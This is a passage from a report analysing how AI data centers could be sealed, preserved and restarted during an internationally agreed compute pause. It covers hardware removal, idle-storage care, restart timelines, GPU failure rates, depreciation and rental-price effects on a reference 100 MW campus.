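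Under commercial law, anyone who holds another person's goods must generally take reasonable care of them. A government may not face the same liability. The US law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence has an exception for goods detained by customs or other law enforcement officers. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that exception to an art collection that customs had returned damaged, and the owner lost. A law that ordered chips removed would therefore need to state who pays for damage, and both sides would need to record the condition of each rack when it changed hands.

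Sealing chips in place raises a different dispute, over who is to blame for damage. If a sealed rack leaks, the owner can accuse the inspectors of blocking the repair, and they can accuse the owner of poor upkeep. It would help to divide the keys, with the owner keeping those to the building, the fire systems and the cooling plant, and inspectors holding those to the rack breakers. Either side could call the other for an emergency repair, which would be recorded on camera.

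Who controls the hardware's release matters as much as who controls the keys. Under the Scher agreement, the technical body must approve every transfer, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If crews had moved the hardware to a warehouse, either government could block its return after the pause ended. Owners and lenders would want the law to set a release date that takes effect unless both governments agree to extend it. Loan terms may also forbid moving the hardware.

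### Taking only one part

Iran's deal also included a cheaper way to disable machines. The IAEA confirmed that Iran had disabled one group of centrifuges at a pilot plant in Natanz by removing their rotors and electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. At Fordow, Iran kept four groups of centrifuges in place but removed the pipework that could connect the groups.

Epoxy would ruin a data center, but removing a part would not. The best part to take is cheap, easy to remove and hard to replace, and the rack can't run without it. In Nvidia's racks there are two main candidates apart from the compute trays:

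- **Switch trays:** Each rack has nine, which connect its accelerators to one another. They are hard to replace because Nvidia designs them. But without them each compute tray can still run alone, with about eight H100-equivalents, and an operator could link the trays through the slower ordinary network.
- **Power shelves:** These convert the building's electricity into the low-voltage current that the trays use, and nothing in the rack runs without them. There are about eight per rack, and crews can remove them without opening the cooling loop.

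The reference campus has about 5,600 power shelves. If two people can remove one in ten minutes, ten crews of four would finish in about six days. The shelves weigh 30 kilograms each and would fill about nine trucks. The accelerators stay in place under seal, so any damage in transit would be to equipment worth a small fraction of their value. A government might also let its power shelves be stored abroad even if it would refuse to send its chips. A breakout would then have to wait for replacement shelves, but several companies make them, and a government that planned to cheat could stockpile spares before the pause began.

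## What happens to a data center left idle, and how long does restart take?

Running machines keep a hall warm and dry, and alarms alert the staff within minutes when a pump fails. In a cold idle, the hall cools, damp air and standing liquid start to damage the equipment, and a fault can go unnoticed for weeks.

NASA has long had to maintain expensive equipment that nobody currently needs. In *Guidance on the Stand Down, Mothball, and Reactivation of Ground Test Facilities*, Volkman and Dunn explain how to shut down test sites such as wind tunnels so that they can run again later. They divide the work into deactivation, the inactive period and reactivation, and warn that saving money in one phase raises costs in another. For example, an owner who skips the draining, drying and record-keeping pays more at restart. They expect that preserving a facility usually costs less than a tenth as much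 as building a new one.

How much preparation an idled campus needs depends on how long the shutdown will last, which the owner may not know. NASA treats a site as on standby if shutdown, idle time and restart together take up to 36 months, and as mothballed if they take longer. A pause of one or two years would count as standby, which needs lighter preparation. If governments then extended the pause past the standby limit, the site would have been prepared too lightly.

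### Coolant loops

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through manifolds (vertical pipes at the back of the rack) to cold plates, which sit on the chips and contain very fine channels. The usual coolant is 25 percent propylene glycol and 75 percent water, with additives against corrosion and microbes.

Copper can corrode in pits that eventually go through the metal. According to IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements*, pitting typically makes copper tubes leak after about two years, the length of the longer pause. That figure applies only to tubes where pitting occurs, and well-treated coolant should prevent most of it. Fungi are harder to detect because they can block a cold plate's channels without showing up in a water sample. In long-term tests at Meta, described in Chen's *The Complexities of Shipping Liquid Cooling AI Systems*, corrosion around cold plates was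 faster at higher coolant temperatures, a problem that a cold loop avoids.

The owner can keep the cooling loops wet or dry them. Wet loops need pumps that run at least occasionally, a bacteria test every quarter and a corrosion inhibitor check every year. IBM recommends dry storage, since microbes need water. *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, by Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, describes the dry storage method. Technicians flush the parts, drain them, fill them with nitrogen under slight pressure and cap the ends. During long storage they check the pressure periodically and top up the gas.

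Drying a whole campus is slow. Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* tells technicians to remove all the trays and then blow compressed air through each manifold for about ten minutes. The trays hold coolant too. If two people need 15 minutes to drain a tray and fill it with nitrogen, ten crews of four would need about four weeks for the reference campus's 12,600 trays. The labor costs only $630,000, but every tray has to be disconnected again, and the fittings wear out. When the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a liquid-cooled supercomputer in Wyoming, in 2024, the listing disclosed faulty connectors that sprayed water.

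Keeping the cooling loops filled looks reasonable for a one-year pause, but drying them is safer if the pause will last two years or its length is unknown. Either way, crews need to finish this work before inspectors seal the racks.

### Boards, optical links and stored data

IBM's *Environmental design criteria* allows switched-off servers to be kept at 5 to 45°C and 8 to 80 percent relative humidity, with a dew point below 27°C. Packed servers should be in a vapor-barrier bag with desiccant to absorb moisture. The 80 percent limit leaves little margin, because dust can absorb enough water from humid air to conduct electricity between contacts. IBM recommends a limit of 60 percent for running equipment, which would also be a better target for an idle hall. Owners therefore have to keep running dehumidifiers while the servers are off.

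Optical links carry data between racks as pulses of light through glass fiber. Dust on the end of a fiber can block the light, so it is best to leave the links plugged in and to cap any open ends. At restart, technicians can measure the light on each link and clean the fiber ends where it is weak.

Flash storage keeps data as trapped electric charge, which slowly leaks away without power, and leaks faster in heat. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, requires a data-center drive at the end of its rated life to hold its data for only three months without power at 40°C. Newer drives in a cool room hold data much longer, though IBM advises against storing even new ones at 38°C or above for more than 180 days. A drive that loses its data can still store new data. An owner would copy everything important elsewhere before the shutdown and treat the drives as blank afterward.

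### Batteries, generators, chillers and transformers

Lead-acid batteries lose charge in storage and are permanently damaged if they stay flat, so manufacturers usually say to recharge them about every six months. Sealed gel batteries typically need replacing after five years of service, and Volkman and Dunn advise removing them at shutdown. Many owners would buy new batteries at restart, so demand would surge if every site restarted at once.

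Diesel picks up water and microbes in storage. The US standard for emergency generators, NFPA 110, requires a yearly fuel test and a monthly run under load. A cold campus needs backup power only for its alarms, cameras and dehumidifiers, so the owner could maintain one or two generators and drain the rest. Volkman and Dunn recommend keeping the air inside a stored generator below 30 percent humidity, much drier than the air in the hall.

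Chillers and pumps deteriorate when idle. Seals decay, and bearings can seize or deform unless someone turns the shafts regularly. Small pump motors, up to about 50 horsepower, usually cost less to replace than to preserve.

Moisture can weaken the insulation of any electrical equipment left without power, and the damage may first show up as a short circuit when someone switches it back on. Large oil-filled transformers should stay energized to keep the oil circulating, and smaller air-cooled ones need heaters or desiccant.

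| Item | Advice for an idle period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 to 27°C, at most 70 percent humidity, monthly inspection | Volkman and Dunn |
| Servers, switched off in place | 5 to 45°C, 8 to 80 percent humidity | IBM |
| Servers, packed | 1 to 60°C, 5 to 80 percent humidity, sealed bag with desiccant | IBM |
| Cold plates and manifolds | Drained, dried, filled with nitrogen, regular pressure checks | Gonzalez and colleagues |
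| Flash drives, new | At most 180 days at 38°C or above | IBM |
| Flash drives, worn out | Three months without power at 40°C | JEDEC |
| Generators | At most 30 percent humidity inside, fuel and oil drained | Volkman and Dunn |

### Software and staff

A machine that has been off for two years has missed two years of security updates, and attackers will know about many of the flaws those updates fix. Its digital certificates, which let machines prove their identity to one another, will have expired. Operators would have to restart the servers on an isolated network and update them before reconnecting them to the internet. They would also need the old passwords and configuration files, and someone who remembers the reasons for any unusual settings.

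That last need may be the hardest to meet. Volkman and Dunn expect training to be a significant part of any reactivation, because experienced people leave. Liquid cooling adds to the problem, since much of the know-how is not yet in any manual. Davis (2026) found in *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* that operators were only beginning to agree on how to maintain these systems and that firm industry guidance was probably still years away.

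At large sites, according to Davis, the building's staff usually look after the pumps and heat exchangers, while the computing team looks after the manifolds and cold plates. At a rented site, the computing team may work for a tenant who stops paying them once the machines are off, so a pause order or the lease would need to name someone to look after the cold plates.

### Interruptions are not dead chips

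Much of the public worry about fragile chips comes from a training run that Meta carried out for its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one about every three hours, and traces about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, shows how these numbers turned into a claim that 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. Meta blamed 148 interruptions on faulty GPUs and 72 on their memory. Scaled up to a year, that gives

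(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent.

But Meta was counting stopped jobs, and in this kind of training all the chips work in step, so one fault can halt all 16,384. Most memory errors go away after the chip swaps in a spare row of memory and restarts. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the software resolved 73 percent of failures.

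*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that the monitoring system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. If each had been a dead chip, the company would have replaced the entire cluster about four times. But the cluster spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

Interruptions have also become less frequent. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a newer Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server.

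Replacement counts are a better guide to how many chips fail permanently. Some of the few available come from Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois. According to Zeoli, its operators replaced four of 448 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual rates are 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100, though two failures are consistent with a true H100 rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. The H100s were also busy only about 20 percent of the time during their early deployment, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025).

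Other parts seem to fail more often. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017. Eight of the 58 incidents required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing the vendor's help. These rates are far above the Delta rates, probably because they include everything in the server.

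At the Delta rates, the reference campus would lose 180 to 410 accelerators in a normal year of operation.

### What two years of rest would do

All of these figures come from machines in use. A cold chip isn't worn by heat and current, so it might last longer. But metal and plastic shrink by different amounts as they cool, which strains the joints between them. Cui and colleagues link one type of error, in which a server loses contact with a GPU, to loose connections and repeated heating and cooling. They also found that most of Delta's serious memory errors occurred on a few GPUs during initial testing. A restart would probably expose weak parts in a similar burst of errors.

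There can be almost no direct evidence yet of how today's racks hold up after two years switched off. Nvidia began shipping its 72-chip racks in volume in early 2025, so almost none could have been off that long by December 2026.

Bitcoin mining provides a rough precedent. When China banned it in 2021, the worldwide network's computing power fell by about half between May and July. Owners shipped many of the machines abroad, and by December the network had returned to its earlier level. Specialized chips can therefore survive several months of idleness and being shipped abroad. But most miners used simple air-cooled machines, some of the recovery came from new equipment, and nobody published a count of the machines that never restarted.

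The second-hand V100s are also encouraging, though their sellers had probably thrown away the dead ones. However, Gonzalez and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee an old device will start again after a halt.

The missing failure rate matters because the hardware is expensive. If 1 percent of the reference campus's computing hardware failed to restart, replacing it would cost $25 million, and at 5 percent it would cost $125 million. Some of the parts might also no longer be in production.

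### Cold or warm?

Warm idle avoids most of the problems with moisture, stagnant coolant and flat batteries, and it reveals faults as they happen. The table compares the annual costs of warm and cold idle at the reference campus, based on the earlier prices for electricity and staff and an assumed idle rack draw of a quarter of full power. Volkman and Dunn put the upkeep of a working facility at 2 to 4 percent of its replacement value per year. Upkeep in the table is 2 percent of the $1.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power at a warm campus, and an assumed 1 percent at a cold one.

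| | Cold idle | Warm idle |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw, with cooling | 1 MW | 30 MW |
| Electricity | $0.6 million | $18 million |
| Staff | $4 million (20 people) | $8 million (40 people) |
| Upkeep of buildings and plant | $15 million | $30 million |
| Total per year | about $20 million | about $56 million |

Warm idle costs about $37 million more per year than cold storage, or $74 million over two years. By the estimates below, it would return the average rack to service about seven weeks sooner, and seven weeks of interest on the campus comes to $26 million. The remaining $48 million equals about 2 percent of the computing hardware's value. So for a two-year pause, warm idle pays for itself only if cold storage would ruin at least 2 percent more of the hardware. For a one-year pause, the threshold is about 0.4 percent. Nobody knows how much more hardware cold storage would ruin well enough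 to say which option is cheaper for two years, but for one year warm idle looks like the better choice.

Owners could also keep the campus powered down, with its cooling loops filled, and turn on the racks in rotation. If each rack ran for one day per quarter, about eight would be on at any time, and the electricity would cost less than $1 million a year. This would refresh the flash drives, reveal faults early and give technicians practice. However, eight racks working together could exceed the Scher agreement's training limit within a month, so inspectors would have to keep them off the network and confirm that they ran only test programs.

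### Restart, step by step

Gonzalez and colleagues begin commissioning with electrical and mechanical inspections. Technicians then introduce liquid and power, set up the controllers and raise the load to its maximum. Combined with the advice from NASA and IBM, a full restart from a drained, cold state would go roughly as follows:

1. Electricians test the insulation, clean and recalibrate the breakers, and restore power in stages. Safety officials check the fire systems and the air.
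2. Mechanics rebuild or replace worn pumps, start the chillers and clean the main coolant loops. For a large loop, IBM calls for at least four hours with cleaning solution, then rinses of an hour and 15 minutes, with the loop drained each time.
3. Crews test each rack for leaks with gas before any liquid goes in. If the gas contains a little hydrogen, a handheld detector can find the exact spot.
4. They fill the racks with coolant, let out trapped air and send samples to a laboratory.
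5. Operators switch on the racks and install two years of updates.
6. They run everything at full load for several days, called burn-in, and replace whatever fails.
7. They reconnect the racks to one another, test the links and try a large job.

Burn-in matters for the cooling loops as well as the chips. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarizes a May 2026 bulletin from the committee that writes most of the industry's cooling guidance. Dissolved air leaves the coolant most easily at high temperatures, which a loop may reach only under heavy load. Cooling problems can therefore appear weeks after a start that seemed successful.

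The next table shows estimated restart times for the reference campus, with ten crews of four working five days a week. The estimates assume that each crew handles five racks a day if the coolant is still in place, two if the racks need refilling, and one if the hardware comes back from a warehouse.

| State during the pause | Site work | Racks | Burn-in and final tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
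| Warm idle | None | None | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Cold, loops kept wet | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Cold, loops drained | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 3 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Hardware in a warehouse | 4 weeks | 14 weeks | 3 weeks | 21 weeks |

Some site work could begin before the pause ended, if inspectors allowed it. Racks that serve finished models could return to service as soon as they passed burn-in, but large training runs would have to wait until nearly everything was reliable. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that even in normal times, a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. With up to 10 minutes to recover from each one, the cluster would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Their method raises that to 80 percent by letting the healthy groups of GPUs keep running. A burst of early failures after a restart would lower both percentages.

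### When every site restarts at once

These estimates assume that the campus can hire ten crews immediately. At the end of a worldwide pause, thousands of sites would need the same technicians, and many small sites would still need their own electrical tests, loop cleaning and inspections.

The speed of recent construction gives a rough idea of what the industry can handle. By Epoch AI's count, it added about 10 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and a 90 percent cut would have idled 13.5 million. If a restart took as much labor as a new installation, the same workforce would need

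13.5 ÷ 10 × 12 ≈ 16 months.

A restart should be easier, since the cables, pipes and racks are already there. But part of the workforce will have found other jobs.

| Labor compared with a new installation | Whole workforce available | Half the workforce available |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 5 months | 11 months |
| One-half | 8 months | 16 months |
| The same | 16 months | 32 months |

The estimate does not depend on how much hardware exists when the pause begins. If the stock keeps tripling every year, the latest year's additions are always two-thirds of the total, and the workforce will have grown along with the stock. If growth slowed before the pause, the queue would be longer.

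Warm sites would mostly avoid this queue because they need few outside crews. The owner of a cold site could avoid some of the wait by keeping 40 restart technicians on the payroll throughout the pause, at about $8 million a year. Interest on the campus is $3.7 million a week, so over a two-year pause the owner would break even if keeping the technicians brought the restart forward by a little over four weeks. The large cloud companies could easily afford this. A neocloud with no revenue and heavy debts would be more likely to let its technicians go, and would then have to wait for a crew while its interest bills continued.

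## How much value does a chip lose in a year of idleness?

An undamaged chip can still be worth less to its owner after a pause. It earns nothing while it is off, and if manufacturers keep improving their products, newer chips will be better than it when the pause ends. In the example below, a one-year-old accelerator loses about 17 percent of its remaining value over two idle years if hardware progress stops during the pause, and more than half if progress continues.

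### Physical, accounting and economic life

Physical life is how long a machine works. For data center GPUs it is about seven to nine years, judging by the retirement dates Zeoli collected. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. The chips still worked when they were retired, which fits the low replacement rates on the Delta cluster.

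Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price in its accounts. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Most large buyers use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year. For the reference campus's $2.5 billion of computing hardware, annual depreciation is $417 million with a six-year life, $500 million with a five-year life, or $833 million with a three-year life.

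A chip's economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The A100, which Amazon first rented out in 2020 at $4.10 an hour, now earns $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 to run, according to Zeoli. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that owners keep such old chips running because a rack with power and cooling has almost no other use, so any income above its running cost is better than leaving it idle. An owner may still retire a chip earlier if a newer one would earn more from the same power supply.

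A pause stops most of the wear on a chip, but depreciation continues on schedule. The chip's economic life shortens only as fast as rival chips improve, so the cost of a pause depends heavily on what chip designers and factories do during it.

### Is six years too long?

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the accounting lives in the companies' latest annual reports. The reports don't list GPUs separately, so the figures cover servers in general.

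| Company | Server life | Latest change | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Cut from six to five for some equipment in January 2025 | $1.0 billion lower in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised to 5.5 for most equipment in January 2025 | $2.6 billion higher in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated | |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated | |
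| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 | $20 million lower expenses in 2023 |

Amazon and Meta made opposite changes on the same day. Amazon's stated reason was the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, says these lives are too long, which makes profits look higher than they are. He estimates the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

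Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded. An accounting life reflects how long a particular company plans to use its equipment, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same server. A company that plans to sell after three years would also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it spreads, which narrows the gap in annual depreciation. A company that picks too long a life eventually has to record the shortfall as an expense. Amazon took about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

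Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued on 18 November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive. But Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips can still work without the accounting being right or the investment earning enough.

The rental evidence suggests that six years is a defensible life for a chip, but spreading its cost evenly over those years is harder to defend. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 will earn half of its six-year cash total in the first two years, while straight-line depreciation charges only a third of its cost. A textbook method that charges more in the early years would match those earnings closely, but Zeoli says nobody in the industry uses it.

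Rapid growth hides the mismatch. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation equals 31 percent of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows by 50 percent a year, and 40 percent when it doesn't grow. A pause that stopped new purchases would push owners toward the higher figure as their fleets aged, and their reported profit margins would fall even if every chip lasted the full six years.

### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

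An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage. By October 2025, the price on one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour. It then rose 38 percent in five months, and other measures of rental prices stayed well above that low for the rest of 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the recovery to a shortage of the newest chips, which sent customers back to older ones.

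No single index covers the whole period. Spot prices are for immediate use and usually exceed contract prices. Advertised prices can also exceed what customers pay. In mid-October 2026 the gap between advertised and transaction prices was 79 cents an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The last row of the table comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

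| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Market rate in the shortage | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Trading platform | 정 |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot | Zeoli |
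| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied | EconoTimes |

The H100's rent recovered but fell relative to that of newer chips. In early September the H100 rented for about half as much per hour as the B200, a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. By late November it rented for less than a third as much, $2.95 against $9.52. The two comparisons come from different price series, so the true change may be smaller.

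The rise in rental prices may already be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in late November. Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes that SpaceX, which rents out accelerators, had cut its Blackwell prices from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic was returning chips. According to Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), AI developers were charging their users less and less in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Developers that lose money on each sale can't keep paying higher rents for long, so owners shouldn't count on 2026 prices after a pause.

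### When better chips keep arriving

Zeoli's example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It runs 70 percent of the time and costs $0.40 an hour to run. At actual spot rents for the first three years and an assumed $2.35 an hour after that, it earns the following:

| Year | Net cash |
|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 |
| 2 | $17,800 |
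| 3 | $14,700 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | about $12,000 each |
| Total | about $101,000 |

Suppose that a pause idles this chip in years two and three while the rest of the industry moves on. When the chip restarts, customers pay the year-four rent, just as they would have without the pause. The owner never recovers the two missing years, which come to

($17,800 + $14,700) ÷ $101,000 ≈ 32 percent

of the chip's lifetime cash. But the first year's income is already in the bank when the pause begins. Measured against the $68,500 still to come, the loss is 47 percent.

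The loss is larger still after discounting, which counts money received later as worth less. At 10 percent interest, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. If each year's cash arrives at the end of the year, the five remaining years are worth about $53,000 at the start of the pause. The two idle years account for $28,300 of that, or 53 percent, because they come first and would have brought in the most cash.

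The chip's age also matters. This table shows the undiscounted cash lost in two idle years:

| Age when the pause begins | Cash lost | Share of lifetime cash | Share of cash still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $50,300 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| One year | $32,500 | 32 percent | 47 percent |
| Two years | $26,700 | 26 percent | 53 percent |
| Three years | $24,000 | 24 percent | 67 percent |

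New chips lose the most value from sitting idle. By Epoch AI's count, about two-thirds of the world's computing power was less than a year old at the start of 2026. A pause that began during such rapid growth would idle much of the hardware in its most profitable years.

The example uses first-year H100 income that reflects an unusual shortage, and its assumption of steady rents after year three may be too optimistic. If rents instead fell by 18 percent a year from year four, as the A100's have on average, idling the chip in years two and three would lose 35 percent of its lifetime cash rather than 32 percent. An idled chip might last longer, but that would recover little of the loss, because many chips last beyond six years anyway and the extra years would come when rents were lowest.

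### When hardware progress stops too

If no better chips appear during the pause, the H100 restarts with the same competitors as before. It can then earn its year-two income two years late, followed by everything else in order. The owner receives all $68,500 and loses only the value of having it sooner. For an interest rate *r* and a pause of *t* years, the share of value lost is

1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*.

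At 10 percent for two years, this gives 1 − 1 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 17 percent. The $53,000 of remaining value falls to $43,800. The chip's age makes no difference to the percentage, but the interest rate does:

| Interest rate | One idle year | Two idle years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 6 percent | 11 percent |
| 8 percent | 7 percent | 14 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 17 percent |
| 15 percent | 13 percent | 24 percent |

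A hyperscaler with cheap money would be near the top of the table, and a heavily indebted neocloud nearer the bottom.

This result depends on rents resuming at their level before the shutdown. They could be lower if customers had found other ways to do the work, or if factories had kept making existing designs and the stockpiled chips reached the market at restart. They could be higher if customers had two years of delayed projects waiting.

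Progress might also slow without stopping. If a two-year pause brought only one year's worth of better chips, the H100 would skip its $17,800 year and restart at $14,700. Its remaining value would be $33,500, a loss of 37 percent. Each year of hardware progress that governments prevent during a pause therefore saves owners of existing chips a lot of money, at the expense of the companies that would have sold the new ones.

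### The same calculation for the reference campus

The reference campus's computing hardware cost as much as 62,500 of Zeoli's H100s. If it is one year old and earns cash in the same pattern, it has $3.3 billion of remaining value at 10 percent interest. An idle period would cost:

| | Progress continues | Progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| One idle year | $1.0 billion (31 percent) | $0.3 billion (9 percent) |
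| Two idle years | $1.8 billion (53 percent) | $0.6 billion (17 percent) |

The H100 example treats the building as a rental cost, so these figures leave out the $1.5 billion of buildings, cooling and power equipment. These hardly go out of date in two years, so the only loss on them is the discount for waiting, about $260 million. Including that loss, a two-year pause costs the campus about $2.0 billion if progress continues and $0.8 billion if progress stops. The 10 percent discount rate already covers the cost of borrowed money, so adding interest to these losses would count it twice. Upkeep in a cold idle adds $20 million a year.

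Recent contracts provide a check on these numbers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that five-year contracts pay $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt per year, or about $1.0 billion to $1.9 billion a year for 100 MW. The scaled H100 pattern implies revenue, before running costs, of about $1.3 billion in year two and $1.1 billion in year three, both toward the low end of that range.

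Contracts of three to six months pay far more, about $40 million per megawatt per year. Jensen Huang used the same figure in a speech on 21 October 2026. At that price, the campus would lose $4 billion in revenue in one idle year, as much as it cost to build. But few owners could expect to earn that much for long, because customers on such short contracts can leave when prices fall.

### Carnegie's estimate of a one-year delay

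The closest published estimate for a site of this size comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. It models a new 100 MW data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and finds that opening a year late would cost $543 million, about 5.5 percent of the site's estimated lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. A delay of 18 months would cost $877 million.

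Their model follows twelve years of operation and then adds a value for the site at the end. It assumes that:

- an accelerator initially rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time;
- rents fall each year as newer chips come out;
- the owner replaces the chips every four years;
- the owner's money costs 6 percent a year after inflation.

A one-year wait at 6 percent costs 5.7 percent by the formula above, almost exactly Carnegie's result. The match makes sense because a late opening usually delays spending as well as income, so the project loses little more than the time value of money. Chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so an owner whose site is a year late can often buy them a year later.

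An owner who has already bought the chips doesn't have that protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A one-year pause starting then would remove up to $2.4 billion of revenue, more than four times the cost of opening late. Carnegie's figure is a reasonable guide for a site still under construction when a pause begins, but it is too low for a running site unless hardware progress stops.

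Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that speed helps a company train better models and win customers from its rivals. A worldwide pause would weaken this argument because rivals would have to stop too.

### Depreciation and write-downs

Accountants keep charging straight-line depreciation on equipment that is temporarily idle. The reference campus would report $417 million a year in depreciation on its computing hardware, with no revenue to set against it. The depreciation uses no cash that year, since the owner paid for the machines when it bought them. Adding it to the lost earnings would count part of the loss twice.

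The owner could reduce the yearly depreciation charge by assuming a longer life for the hardware. As Sean explains, a company applies such a change only to future charges. If the owner of one-year-old hardware added two years to the five remaining, the yearly charge would fall from $417 million to $298 million. The longer life would be accurate if hardware progress had stopped. Otherwise, the equipment would still be losing value as fast as before, and the owner would be assuming too long a life for it, as Burry accuses the industry of doing already.

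An idling order would also require the owner to check whether the hardware was still worth its book value, the part of the purchase price not yet charged as depreciation. If it isn't, the owner has to reduce the book value at once and report the difference as a loss, called a write-down or an impairment. American and international accounting rules set different tests for this, and the difference matters for the one-year-old H100, which has a book value of $33,333. Suppose a two-year pause begins and better chips keep arriving, so the owner expects $12,000 a year from it for three years after the restart.

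- **US rules** compare the book value with all expected future cash, without discounting. The chip should still earn $36,000, so it passes and the owner reports no write-down.
- **International rules**, which companies in Europe and much of Asia use, compare the book value with discounted future cash, or with the resale price if that is higher. The future cash is worth $24,700, so unless the chip would sell for more, the owner writes off about $8,700.

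Under international accounting rules, the owner of the reference campus would write down its machines by about $540 million. An American owner of the same machines would report no write-down, although the economic loss would be identical.

A small drop in expected rent could turn the American result from no loss into a large one. If the expected rent after the pause fell about 6 percent, from $2.35 an hour to just below $2.21, the chip's future cash would fall below its book value, and the owner would have to write it down to market value. If buyers used the same 10 percent discount, the market value would be about $22,800 and the write-down $10,500. Across the reference campus, the write-downs would total about $660 million.

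H100 rents moved by more than 14 cents in a single month in 2026, so many owners could fail the test at about the same time. US rules also prohibit owners from reversing the write-down if rents recover, while international rules allow it.

### When a customer doesn't renew

A chip's market rent matters only if a customer wants that chip. *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (Deccan Chronicle, November 2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had declined to renew a rental of AI computing from Oracle and had been turning off the capacity over the preceding months. The hardware used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Microsoft had agreed to the rental in 2023 to run a new version of its Bing search engine, according to *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (杨, 2026).

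Oracle responded that demand for its older chips remained strong. In September it had said it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20 percent above the original price. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft builds its own data centers and can be selective, while a smaller customer may take whatever is available. Oracle's statement also doesn't show how many customers left instead of renewing.

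The date a contract ends could matter as much to the owner of an idled campus as the average rent. If the contract survives the pause and has three years left when the machines restart, the old price may still apply. If it expires while the machines are off, the owner has to find a customer for chips that are two years older, while every other owner whose contract expired is doing the same.

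## Would chip factories keep running, and what would happen at restart?

An idled chip's value at restart depends partly on how many newer chips factories made during the pause. Those newer chips would also add to the hardware overhang, the unused computing power that becomes available at once when a pause ends.

### From wafer to server

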